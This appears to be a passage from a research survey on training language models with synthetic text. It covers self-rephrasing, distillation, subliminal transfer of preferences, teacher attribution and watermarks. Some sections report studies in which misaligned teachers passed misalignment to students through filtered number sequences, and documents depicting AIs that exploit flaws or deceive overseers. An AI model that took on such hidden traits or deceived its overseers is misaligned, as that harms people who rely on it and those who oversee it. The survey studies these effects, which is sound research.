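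Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of science questions, common sense, mathematics and programming after training on its own text, though the largest gain in mathematics soon faded. Training on real text didn't reproduce the gains in mathematics and programming. Llama 3.2 1B made small gains on comprehension tests after training on its own text, but real text often worked as well or better. Its own text didn't improve its mathematics, and both kinds of text made it worse at programming.

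The researchers then swapped the text between models. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained most from its own text, less from Qwen2.5-7B's, and still less from Qwen3-8B's, which is larger and more capable but had different training. Llama's text helped Qwen2.5-0.5B least and often harmed it. Llama did no better with Qwen2.5-0.5B's text than with its own, and did worse on two tests, so Qwen's text isn't better training material for every model. If the gains came from distillation, more capable generators should also have produced larger gains, but the Qwen student showed the opposite. The Llama student's results are weaker evidence, because it gained little from any text.

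NLL did not predict which text helped, so this result supports the familiarity account less than it first appears to. At the highest sampling temperature, Qwen's text and Llama's text had similar average NLLs under the Qwen student (9.10 and 9.01), but only Qwen's text helped. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that a student needs text that is compatible with its existing abilities in some way that average probability doesn't capture, but they did not measure this compatibility directly.

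An NLL of 9 also means that the student typically gave each token a probability of about one in 8,000, compared with about one in two to one in four for Koh and colleagues' rewrites. Text with an NLL of 9 is probably mostly incoherent, so the student can hardly have learned facts or reasoning from it. The training seems to have brought out abilities the student already had, and perhaps some habits that pass easily between related models.

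Qwen2.5 may be unusually easy to improve in this way. Alemohammad and colleagues cite earlier research in which Qwen2.5-Math improved after reinforcement learning with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. Koh and colleagues also used students from the Qwen2.5 family, so their finding that a close generator is as good as a strong one needs to be repeated with other students.

### Who writes the questions

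A generator can also write the questions, which determine what the student practises. In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the student and teacher fixed and varied the questions. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point in it. This is distillation in Hinton's sense, and all the feedback comes from the teacher.

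The table gives average scores on six tests for three of the pairings. The "trained writer" is a copy of the student trained with reinforcement learning to ask useful questions.

| Student and teacher | Student before | Student's own questions | Existing question set | Trained writer | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Qwen3-1.7B from a 4B model | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
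| Programming: Qwen3-4B from a 4B model | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Programming: Qwen3-4B from a 30B model | 28.7 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 |

In mathematics, questions that the student wrote without any training in how to ask them closed 68% of the gap to the teacher. A question evidently doesn't have to come from a stronger model to be useful. The student can write the question itself and gain the teacher's knowledge from the feedback on its answer.

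In the programming experiment with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, Sun and colleagues also had the teacher write the questions. Before further training, the teacher's questions worked better than the student's on two of three tests. After both writers were trained, their questions were about equally useful. On one of the tests, LiveCodeBench, the student reached about 35% using its own questions, slightly above the teacher's score of 33.7%. Sun and colleagues present these results as trends and don't report how much they vary between runs.

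The writer's training rewarded questions that gave a high value of

$$s=\min\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega$$

over the tokens of the student's answer. Here $\delta$ is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's preferences, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale, and $\omega$ is the share of the teacher's probability that falls on tokens the student already considers likely. A question scores well when the teacher disagrees with the student about options within the student's reach. The score thus combines strength with familiarity, but familiarity contributed little in a separate test on 1,500 existing questions. Disagreement alone had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how much the student learned from a question, and the full score had one of 0.75.

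The bottom two rows of the table suggest that the distance between student and teacher still matters. The 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 8 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one, but the same student scored lower after training on the larger teacher's answers, whatever the source of the questions. The capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues described for pretraining would produce this pattern.

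*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) removed the outside teacher as well. Given only topic names, Google's Gemma 4 E2B wrote questions with worked answers and discarded those it couldn't answer consistently. It then answered each remaining question unaided and learned from a slowly updated copy of itself that could also see the worked answer. When the model answered directly, its average over three tests rose from 38.3 to 45.6. Training on human-written questions raised the average to 44.6 with the model's own answers and to 46.6 with human reference solutions.

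The gain is unlikely to come from new knowledge. On MMLU, the model's score rose from 37.5% to 47.7% when it answered directly, but only from 69.9% to 71.1% when it could write out its reasoning first. The training apparently let it answer some questions directly that it previously could answer only by reasoning. The worked answers were important, since using ones from different problems on the same topic gave a gain of only 2.7 points. They didn't all have to be right, though. When Sick and colleagues left out the usual filtering and made three quarters of the final answers wrong, the model still improved by 3.3 points.

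### Where more data replaces the teacher

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* measured how a teacher's advantage shrinks as the training data grow, using Tülu 3, a collection of 939,000 instructions with responses. The teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, was first trained on the same examples as the students. Some students then learned from the teacher's probabilities, and others learned only from the written responses.

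With 10,000 examples, distillation raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 44.7 and that of a 3-billion-parameter student from 26.9 to 29.3. With all 939,000 examples, it barely changed their scores, which went from 51.6 to 51.5 for the larger student and from 40.7 to 40.8 for the smaller. A 1-billion-parameter student still gained 0.9 points with the full dataset. The distilled students had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning before they were trained on the teacher's probabilities, so some of the gain with few examples may come from longer training.

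The advantage returned when the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is the same size as the previous teacher but which Meta had trained on far more instruction data and with human feedback. With the full dataset, the 8-billion-parameter student improved by about 4 points. The student, the questions and the size of the teacher were the same, so the improvement came from the teacher's additional training. However, two of the five tests measure how well a model follows instructions, so part of the improvement may reflect habits of response more than knowledge or reasoning.

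### A skill that passed from teacher to student

A clear case of distillation requires a generator that is better than the student at something but otherwise very similar, so that differences in size or unfamiliar wording don't confound the comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) made such a generator by training a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math with reinforcement learning on 7,500 competition problems, rewarding correct final answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on correct solutions to those problems, using either its own solutions or the copy's.

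| Model | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Original, fine-tuned on its own correct solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Original, fine-tuned on the copy's solutions | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| The copy | 80.9% | 74.8% |

Training on its own solutions raised the model's test score by 0.8 points, while training on the copy's solutions raised it by 11.6. Practice with the format can't explain the difference, because the model's own solutions had passed the same check. A lack of solutions to hard problems probably can't either, since the model had 256 attempts at each problem and usually got 64% of them right. If nearly any training brought out hidden ability in a Qwen2.5 model, its own solutions should have helped more. The copy's solutions weren't noticeably longer and contained no more words such as "wait" that signal a change of mind. The copy had learned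 to write better solutions, and the model learned to do the same by training on them.

This is distillation as defined here, even though the teacher started as a copy of the student and was no larger. The teacher gained its skill by attempting problems and finding out which answers were right, so a developer can create such a teacher without access to a stronger model.

The developer may not need the teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that small Qwen2.5 models improved more through reinforcement learning than by imitating a 14-billion-parameter teacher, even when the imitation used only the teacher's correct solutions. Imitating a version of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning worked slightly better than imitating the 14-billion-parameter model, so the closer teacher was again at least as good as the stronger one.

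It is less clear whether a stronger teacher also lets a student solve problems that were previously beyond it. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues separate accuracy, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from capability, the chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\mathrm{Cap}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt, and $N$ is the number of problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so raising its success rate to 80% greatly improves accuracy but barely increases capability.

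Kim, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on a teacher's solutions, using only problems the student could already sometimes solve. The student's accuracy rose but its capability did not. A model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures. They infer that only new knowledge extends what a student can do, and that better patterns of reasoning just make it more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds a similar gain in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but attributes it to new reasoning patterns. Neither comparison can show which explanation is right, because DeepSeek's responses gave its students new facts, new methods and a lot of extra practice at the same time.

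## Whether the student takes on the generator's traits

Benchmark scores measure how well a student performs, but not how closely it resembles its generator. A student might also take on the generator's preferences, values or style. These traits make a good test because an experimenter can give the generator a trait unrelated to the source text. If that trait then appears in the student but not in a control student, it must have come from the generator.

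### Preferences that pass through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and the teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only outputs made up of numbers and separators. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these, without the prompt about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

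*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students in Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Some of Cloud and colleagues' teachers were broadly misaligned, meaning they acted against people's intentions in many settings. Their number sequences made students misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

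Preferences did not pass between models with independent starting parameters, which fits a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, if the teacher and student start from the same parameters and suitable conditions hold, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

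A simple case shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_0+\varepsilon d$ the teacher's, where $d$ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its preference and $\varepsilon$ is small. On an input $x$, the two models' outputs differ by about $\varepsilon J_x d$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

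$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\varepsilon\sum_x J_x^{\top}J_x\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\varepsilon\sum_x\lVert J_x d\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student started from other parameters, its outputs would also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to $d$, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

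Even when the teacher and student share an initialization, the theorem doesn't imply that the preference will become strong enough to notice. It also applies only loosely to the procedure above, because the teacher's preference comes from a prompt rather than changed parameters, and the student is trained on sampled numbers rather than the teacher's full outputs.

### How much the shared start matters

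Later experiments suggest that the effect is more fragile than it first appeared, and less dependent on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced it to the tokens at which teacher and student would make different predictions. When they left those tokens out of the training loss, the effect disappeared.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned. When they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on, transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size. Transfer vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen2.5-7B student that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with an empty one.

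Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small open model, so the effect can occur without LoRA. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table gives the share of runs in which the student ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had, and the median rise in that preference in those runs.

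| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

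The student and the generator therefore don't need to share a starting point, but the effect is usually slight when they don't. The largest transfers between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that it became worse at modelling language.

Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs where the teacher and student were different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did. So a shared base model gives a clear advantage when students learn from text alone, but not when they also see the teacher's probabilities.

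### Faithful paraphrases

Paraphrased sentences can also carry preferences, and they are closer to ordinary training data than number sequences are. Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They used a system prompt to instruct the teacher to love one animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects several times each. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words connected with the animal.

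Gisler and colleagues compared students trained on these paraphrases with students trained on paraphrases from the same model without the animal prompt. The first group's preference was 19.1 points stronger for dolphins and 11.1 points stronger for eagles. It was only 2 to 3 points stronger for elephants and wolves, and the increase for owls could have been due to chance. They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that attacked dolphins, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

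If the teacher rewrote the page about Ilse Maren, it might write "Bergen was her birthplace" where the neutral model would write "she was born in Bergen". Both are faithful to the page, but a slight tendency across thousands of such choices is apparently enough to pass on the preference. A faithfulness check like Yu and Xiong's therefore can't rule out that a rewrite carries traits of its generator, and neither can the sentence embeddings that Maini and colleagues used to look for leakage.

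*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the result with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Kotha and colleagues used as both generator and student. A preference for tigers passed to the student through paraphrased instruction data, and a single steering vector, a fixed direction in the model's internal activations, mediated the effect.

Paraphrasing can also weaken the transfer, depending on what the researchers paraphrase. Gisler and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found less transfer when they reworded the student's task prompt so that it no longer matched the teacher's. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that traits passed between different models even after another model had paraphrased every training sample. But according to Gisler and colleagues, the filtered text in an earlier version of that research still contained associations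 with the trait, so the text's meaning may account for some of the transfer.

### What this means for same-model controls

A same-model control removes the capability gap, but it also creates the best conditions for subliminal learning.

This is a limited problem for the QuALITY results, because the student can only take on traits that differ between it and the teacher. When the teacher is an unmodified copy of the student, the two differ only in the teacher's prompt, which contains the article and an instruction such as to write like Wikipedia. That instruction could act like the system prompt about owls and make the student more careful or explicit in general, including when it answers test questions. Part of the gain would then come from a habit that the developer requested, but still not from a better-informed teacher.

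The concern is greater when the generator is a modified copy of the student, like the mathematics teacher that Kim, Shrestha and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Their student probably learned mostly from the reasoning in the solutions, but it may have picked up some of the skill from their incidental wording. If so, the same solutions would help an unrelated student less.

Two models can belong to the same family without meeting these conditions. Models of different sizes can't share starting parameters, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments the effect between sizes was small. So subliminal learning probably doesn't explain why, in Koh and colleagues' experiments, students with up to 3 billion parameters learned well from Qwen2.5 generators with 7 and 14 billion.

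The transfer of traits that the text doesn't openly describe should matter even less for students that start from random parameters. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with teacher probabilities, a Pythia model that had completed only 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing from later, more strongly biased teachers. A student in pretraining can still learn values from a generator, but probably from what the text openly describes.

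### Opposite content from the same generators

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether documents about AI affect how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. It used 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action, such as reporting a security flaw or exploiting it. For each question, generators wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news stories, lectures and film synopses.

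The researchers then pretrained students with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, mixing in about 1% synthetic documents from one of the two sets. The table shows how often the students chose the misaligned action before any instruction tuning. The held-out questions came from textbooks, and no generator wrote documents for them.

| Training text | Questions with documents | Held-out questions |
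|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

This opposite-content control tests whether students absorb the generators' own values. If they absorbed those values regardless of the documents' content, both sets of documents should have moved the students in the same direction. Instead, the two groups of students ended up 42 points apart. If the same generators wrote both sets in the same proportions, the documents' content must explain that difference.

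That condition probably holds only approximately. Tice and colleagues used six generators, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two versions of OLMo. They list all six for both sets together and don't give each generator's share of either set. A model trained to be safe might refuse more often to write about an AI that deceives its overseers, and the two sets would then differ in which models wrote them as well as in content. But such an imbalance could hardly produce a 42-point gap, given that the documents themselves describe an AI choosing one of the actions in the test.

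The result is weaker for the misaligned documents. Each question had two options, so choosing at random would give the misaligned action 50% of the time, and the student trained on ordinary web text was already close to that at 45%. The misaligned documents raised the rate by 6 points to 51%, which looks more like random choice than a preference for misaligned actions. They had no effect on the held-out questions. After instruction tuning and preference training, students trained with these documents chose misaligned actions less often than those trained on ordinary web text alone.

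The generators' dispositions may help explain this asymmetry. One of the misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues print describes an AI that hides a security flaw, but presents the case as a safety study and discusses how to prevent such deception. A student could learn from this document that deceptive AI exists and that people disapprove of it. A generator with no disposition against deception might have written a more persuasive document. The opposite-content control can't detect this influence, because it would be present in both sets of documents.

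Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a more even effect in an invented world where a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, using 190 million tokens for each. They then fine-tuned both versions on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximized profit 92% of the time.

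These motives were easy to override. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposing motive. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13% in the first version, and the share that maximized profit fell from 92% to 46% in the second. Yet the first version still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A student's stated values may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will act.

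### The same template with three generators

Another way to look for the generator's influence is to keep the requested content the same and change the generator. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) did this in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, where they tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. Three small commercial models each wrote 1,000 documents from the same template, which presented concern for animals as something that helpful AI systems naturally develop. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each set, then tested each copy on ANIMA, their set of 26 questions on subjects such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes.

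Llama scored 10.2% before any training. It scored 46.7% after training on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% on those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% on those from Grok-4-Fast. The Grok documents therefore produced about three quarters of the gain that the Gemini documents did. Most of the gain seems to come from the template's instructions or from training on any coherent documents, but the Gemini documents still led to scores 8 to 9 points higher than the other two sets.

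Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the generators' training objectives explain the difference. In their view, Gemini kept more of the values related to compassion because its developers trained it for a broad range of tasks, while models optimized for reasoning or speed may neglect ethical nuance. If they are right, some of Gemini's values reached the student even though all three generators had the same instructions.

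There are more ordinary explanations. The comparison fixes the number of documents but not their length, so a generator that wrote more would have given Llama more to learn from. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with research papers and legal opinions, only the amount of text predicted how useful a generator's rewrites were. Gemini may also have followed the template more closely. Ordinary instruction data with little about animals raised Llama's score to between 17% and 20%, so ANIMA scores also depend partly on the ability to answer questions.

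The scoring could favour Gemini too, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge. If Llama picked up Gemini's way of weighing an argument, the judge might rate its answers more highly even if its values hadn't changed. The reported significance levels, 0.0002 against Grok and 0.0009 against Claude, don't account for this. They also don't account for chance differences between training runs, because the researchers trained only one student on each generator's documents.

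Differences in the text or the scoring seem a more likely explanation than a direct transfer of values. Llama shares no starting parameters with any of the three generators, so subliminal learning should be weak, and the template left little room for the generators' texts to express different views about animals. A simple check would be to compare the students' ANIMA scores with the generators' own. If Gemini did not score highest among the generators, direct transfer of values would be hard to defend.

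### Recognizing the teacher from the student's sentences

Style passes between models more readily than hidden preferences do, and researchers use it to identify which model taught a student. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the outputs of one of five larger models and tried to identify the teacher from GPT-2's own writing.

Comparing a student's text with each candidate teacher's text identified the right teacher little better than chance. A student's text also wasn't reliably more predictable to its own teacher than to other models. Wadhwa and colleagues had more success when they replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The young engineer designed" became "determiner, adjective, noun, verb". They trained a simple classifier to recognize each teacher by the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' text, then applied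 it to the students' text. It picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing.

Many developers train a student further after it has learned from a teacher, which could erase the habits it picked up from the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 public models that other groups had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning and without new text from R1. The method of Wadhwa and colleagues traced 9 of the 12 to R1 from their answers to mathematical questions, but only 1 from their replies in conversation.

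Jang and colleagues also used parts of speech, but they discarded patterns that all the candidate teachers use about equally often. They then checked whether a student's patterns were closer to a candidate's than the other candidates' patterns were. This method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models with each of four sets of questions. It also correctly found that the two base models, which had not yet been trained on R1's text, did not resemble R1. The teacher's sentence patterns evidently persist through a good deal of later training.

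Students can pick up these habits even when they and the teacher start from different models. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes two students that learned from GPT models, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B. Its attribution method assigned both to the GPT family rather than to Qwen or Llama. When student and teacher start from the same model, style can also pass through data that seems to have none. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), students trained on numerical labels from a teacher that preferred pandas. Their wording became more like the teacher's, even when the comparison ignored animal names.

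A student can write in its generator's patterns even if every fact it learned came from the source text.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a trace added on purpose. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a random "green list" containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The generator slightly raises the probability of green tokens at each step. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

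Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a student trained on watermarked text also favours green tokens. Suppose a tester scores $N$ tokens from the student and finds $S$ green ones. If the student never trained on watermarked text, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of a count at least this high is

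$$p=\Pr(B\ge S),\qquad B\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\,0.25)$$

With 10,000 tokens, the expected count is 2,500 and the standard deviation is about 43. A count of 2,700 would be 4.6 standard deviations above the expected count, which happens by chance about twice in a million tests. The formula is valid only if the tester counts each combination of preceding tokens and next token once, and leaves out combinations that the prompt could have supplied. Without these precautions, the test wrongly flagged models that had never trained on watermarked text.

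Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on them. When only 5% of the training text carried a watermark, they could detect traces of it in the student with $p$ below $10^{-5}$ using the student's token probabilities, without knowing which texts the student was trained on. With access only to the student's written answers, they needed about 10% of the text to be watermarked.

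Their benchmark results show why a trace is poor evidence about the cause of a gain. Every student trained on the same amount of generated text, and only the watermarked share varied. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the average score was 15.8 with no watermarked text and 15.7 when all of it was watermarked, the same as before any fine-tuning. A student could therefore carry an unmistakable trace of its generator without having gained anything on these tests. A gain can also occur without such a trace, since fine-tuning on text with no watermark raised the MMLU score from 28.4 to 33.6.

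*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a more sensitive test that also needs only the student's written answers. The test computes how a separate small model's parameters would have to change to make those answers more probable. It then removes the changes that text from clean models would also cause, and checks whether the remainder points in the direction associated with the secret key. With the threshold set to wrongly flag one clean model in a thousand, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Sander and colleagues' method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

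Chang and colleagues also split the change in a student's parameters into a part that training on unmarked text would produce and a part due to the watermark, and they defined the two parts to be at right angles. A small step along the watermark's direction erased the trace, while much larger steps along the task's direction left it detectable. The trace and what the student learns about the task are therefore at least partly independent.

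Watermarks may make tests of this kind easier to apply. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. A developer who describes a generator as small and independent could check whether that generator was trained on text from a watermarked model. Sentence patterns are less suited to this check because models connected by distillation may write too similarly for a tester to tell which one was the teacher, as Jang and colleagues warn.

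## What the experiments control for, and a design that combines them

Finding out why a student's score rose requires comparing it with other students, because its resemblance to its generator shows only where its training text came from. Researchers have used eight main kinds of comparison, and none rules out every alternative explanation.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
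| Weaker generator | That the gain requires a generator far stronger than the student | How much the generator's better reading or instruction tuning contributes |
| Same model as generator and student | That the gain requires knowledge or skill the student lacked | Habits that the prompt brings out, practice at answering, and what a stronger teacher would add |
| No outside teacher | That the gain requires text from a model trained on other data | Whether plain paraphrases would work as well, and how much an outside embedding model helped |
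| Size ladder | That the gain keeps rising steeply with the generator's size | Knowledge that all the generators share, and a capacity gap that hides distillation |
| Larger student | That the gain shrinks as soon as the student grows | Distillation into students that are still far weaker than the generator |
| Held-out loss | That the gain is only practice with the format of a test | Knowledge from the generator that helps to predict ordinary text |
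| Ensemble | That the synthetic text helps only by packing two models into one | Distillation from an outside teacher |
| Opposite content | That students take on the generators' values whatever the documents describe | Influences present in both sets of documents, and any transfer of knowledge |

Size ladders have a further weakness, because a small generator may have learned from a larger one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Google used an undisclosed larger model in both pretraining and post-training for Gemma 3, and that the smaller Qwen 3 models learned from larger ones in post-training.

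These results are hard to combine because the studies use different students, sources and tests. A single experiment that trains six students on the same sources could separate more of the explanations.

### Six students and one library

Suppose the aim is to teach a small library to an instruction-tuned model. Six copies of the model train on the same number of tokens, with the same share of general web text. Every copy trains on the library's documents, and the copies differ only in the text that makes up the remaining tokens.

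| Student | Added text | Compare with | The difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same documents again | The starting model | What repetition teaches |
| Fresh | New human-written text | Repeat | The value of more real text |
| Rules | The documents as reformatted by a simple program | Repeat | Variety and format without a language model |
| Self | Rephrasings by the starting model | Rules | Competent rewriting |
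| Strong | Rephrasings by a stronger model | Self | Better rewriting plus distillation |
| Topic | Text that the stronger model writes from titles alone | Fresh | The value of what the stronger model already knows |

The program for Rules could strip out menus, shuffle sentences, and make questions by blanking out names and dates. "Maren was born in Bergen" would become "Maren was born in ____", followed by the answer "Bergen". The rules should leave sentences readable, since Maini and colleagues found that random deletions and synonym swaps worked much worse than rephrasing.

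Fresh text is easy to add in pretraining, where it can be unseen pages from the same web collection. With a small set of documents, new text on other subjects doesn't contain the answers to the test, so adding it mainly measures how much the student benefits from not rereading the same words. Human-written text about the same documents would be a better match for the rephrasings. For QuALITY, Yang and colleagues compared their student's summaries with human ones from a related dataset, but there is far too little such human text to fill a budget of hundreds of millions of tokens.

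Strong and Topic should use the same generator. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* did this with Mistral-7B and kept the lengths similar, at about 550 tokens for a polished rephrasing and 450 for a textbook chapter. Self and Strong should use the same prompts. All the added texts about the library need the same labels. Han and colleagues found in preliminary tests that accuracy fell when they left out details such as a story's title and author, so an unlabelled Rules student could lose to a labelled Self student only because its texts lacked labels.

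In pretraining from scratch, there is no capable starting model to write the rephrasings, so a generator pretrained on the student's own corpus would have to write them, as in Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining.

### Why the effects may not add up

Let $S_0$ be the starting model's score. The gain of the student trained on the stronger model's rephrasings splits into four steps:

$$S_{\text{Strong}}-S_0=(S_{\text{Repeat}}-S_0)+(S_{\text{Rules}}-S_{\text{Repeat}})+(S_{\text{Self}}-S_{\text{Rules}})+(S_{\text{Strong}}-S_{\text{Self}})$$

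This sum is always correct because the intermediate scores cancel. But the size of each step can depend on choices that aren't in the equation, so a step measured in one setting may differ in size in another.

The choice of prompt, for example, changes how much rewriting helps. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 factual questions. They gave every method the same number of training steps and about 4 billion words of generated text. The model scored 7.4% before training, 15.9% after repeating the pages, 25.7% with paraphrases and 47.9% with questions and answers. It scored 63.3% with their own method, in which a model first proposes ways to study each page and then applies them. The three kinds of rewriting therefore beat repetition by 10, 32 and 47 points.

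The 22-point advantage of questions and answers over paraphrases also depends on the test. It almost disappeared on questions about extracting information from company reports, where questions and answers scored 44.2% and paraphrases 43.9%.

The effects of prompt and generator can also interact. Han and colleagues' stronger generator helped when it wrote documents but hardly at all when it wrote answers to questions. Testing only one of these formats would give a misleading estimate of what a stronger generator adds. Testing each generator with each format would reveal the interaction but would require training more student models.

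Some interventions have overlapping effects because they teach the student the same thing. If shuffled sentences are enough for a student to learn where Maren was born, a good paraphrase can't add to what it learns about that fact. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to rise, so whatever an experimenter adds last looks less useful.

The last step in the sum needs particular care. With $R$ for the benefit of rewording and $K$ for the benefit of distillation,

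$$S_{\text{Strong}}-S_{\text{Self}}=\big[R(\text{Strong})-R(\text{Self})\big]+K(\text{Strong})$$

if the starting model has nothing of its own to distil into a copy of itself. When the stronger model also rewrites at least as well, the difference is an upper limit on distillation. It isn't one if the stronger model writes more repetitive text.

### The published QuALITY figures

Kotha and colleagues' experiments supply three of the six students. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained at most 3.5 points from the repeated articles and 16.6 from its own rephrasings. A 70-billion-parameter generator added 1.2 points to what the 8-billion-parameter one achieved. Taken at face value, the figures give

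$$\underbrace{3.5}_{\text{repetition}}+\underbrace{(16.6-3.5)}_{\text{rewriting}}+\underbrace{1.2}_{\text{stronger generator}}=17.8\ \text{points}$$

On this reckoning rewriting contributed 13.1 points, or 74% of the total, and the stronger generator 7%.

However, the 16.6 points come from training on 840 million tokens, while the comparison of generators stopped at 420 million. If the gain from the student's own text was about 15 points at 420 million tokens, as the log-linear trend suggests, rewriting contributed about 11.5 points and the total was about 16.2. On that estimate, the stronger generator's share is still only 7%, but nobody knows whether its 1.2 points would have grown or shrunk with another 420 million tokens.

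The 1.2 points are also uncertain. QuALITY has 4,609 questions, and a student that answers 60% of them correctly has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{4609}}\approx0.7\ \text{points}$$

The difference between two such students has a standard error of about 1 point if their errors are independent. It is probably somewhat lower, because both students answer the same questions. With a standard error of 1 point, the stronger generator's contribution could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to 3.2 points. Even 3.2 points would be less than a fifth of the total gain, although this range doesn't account for differences between training runs.

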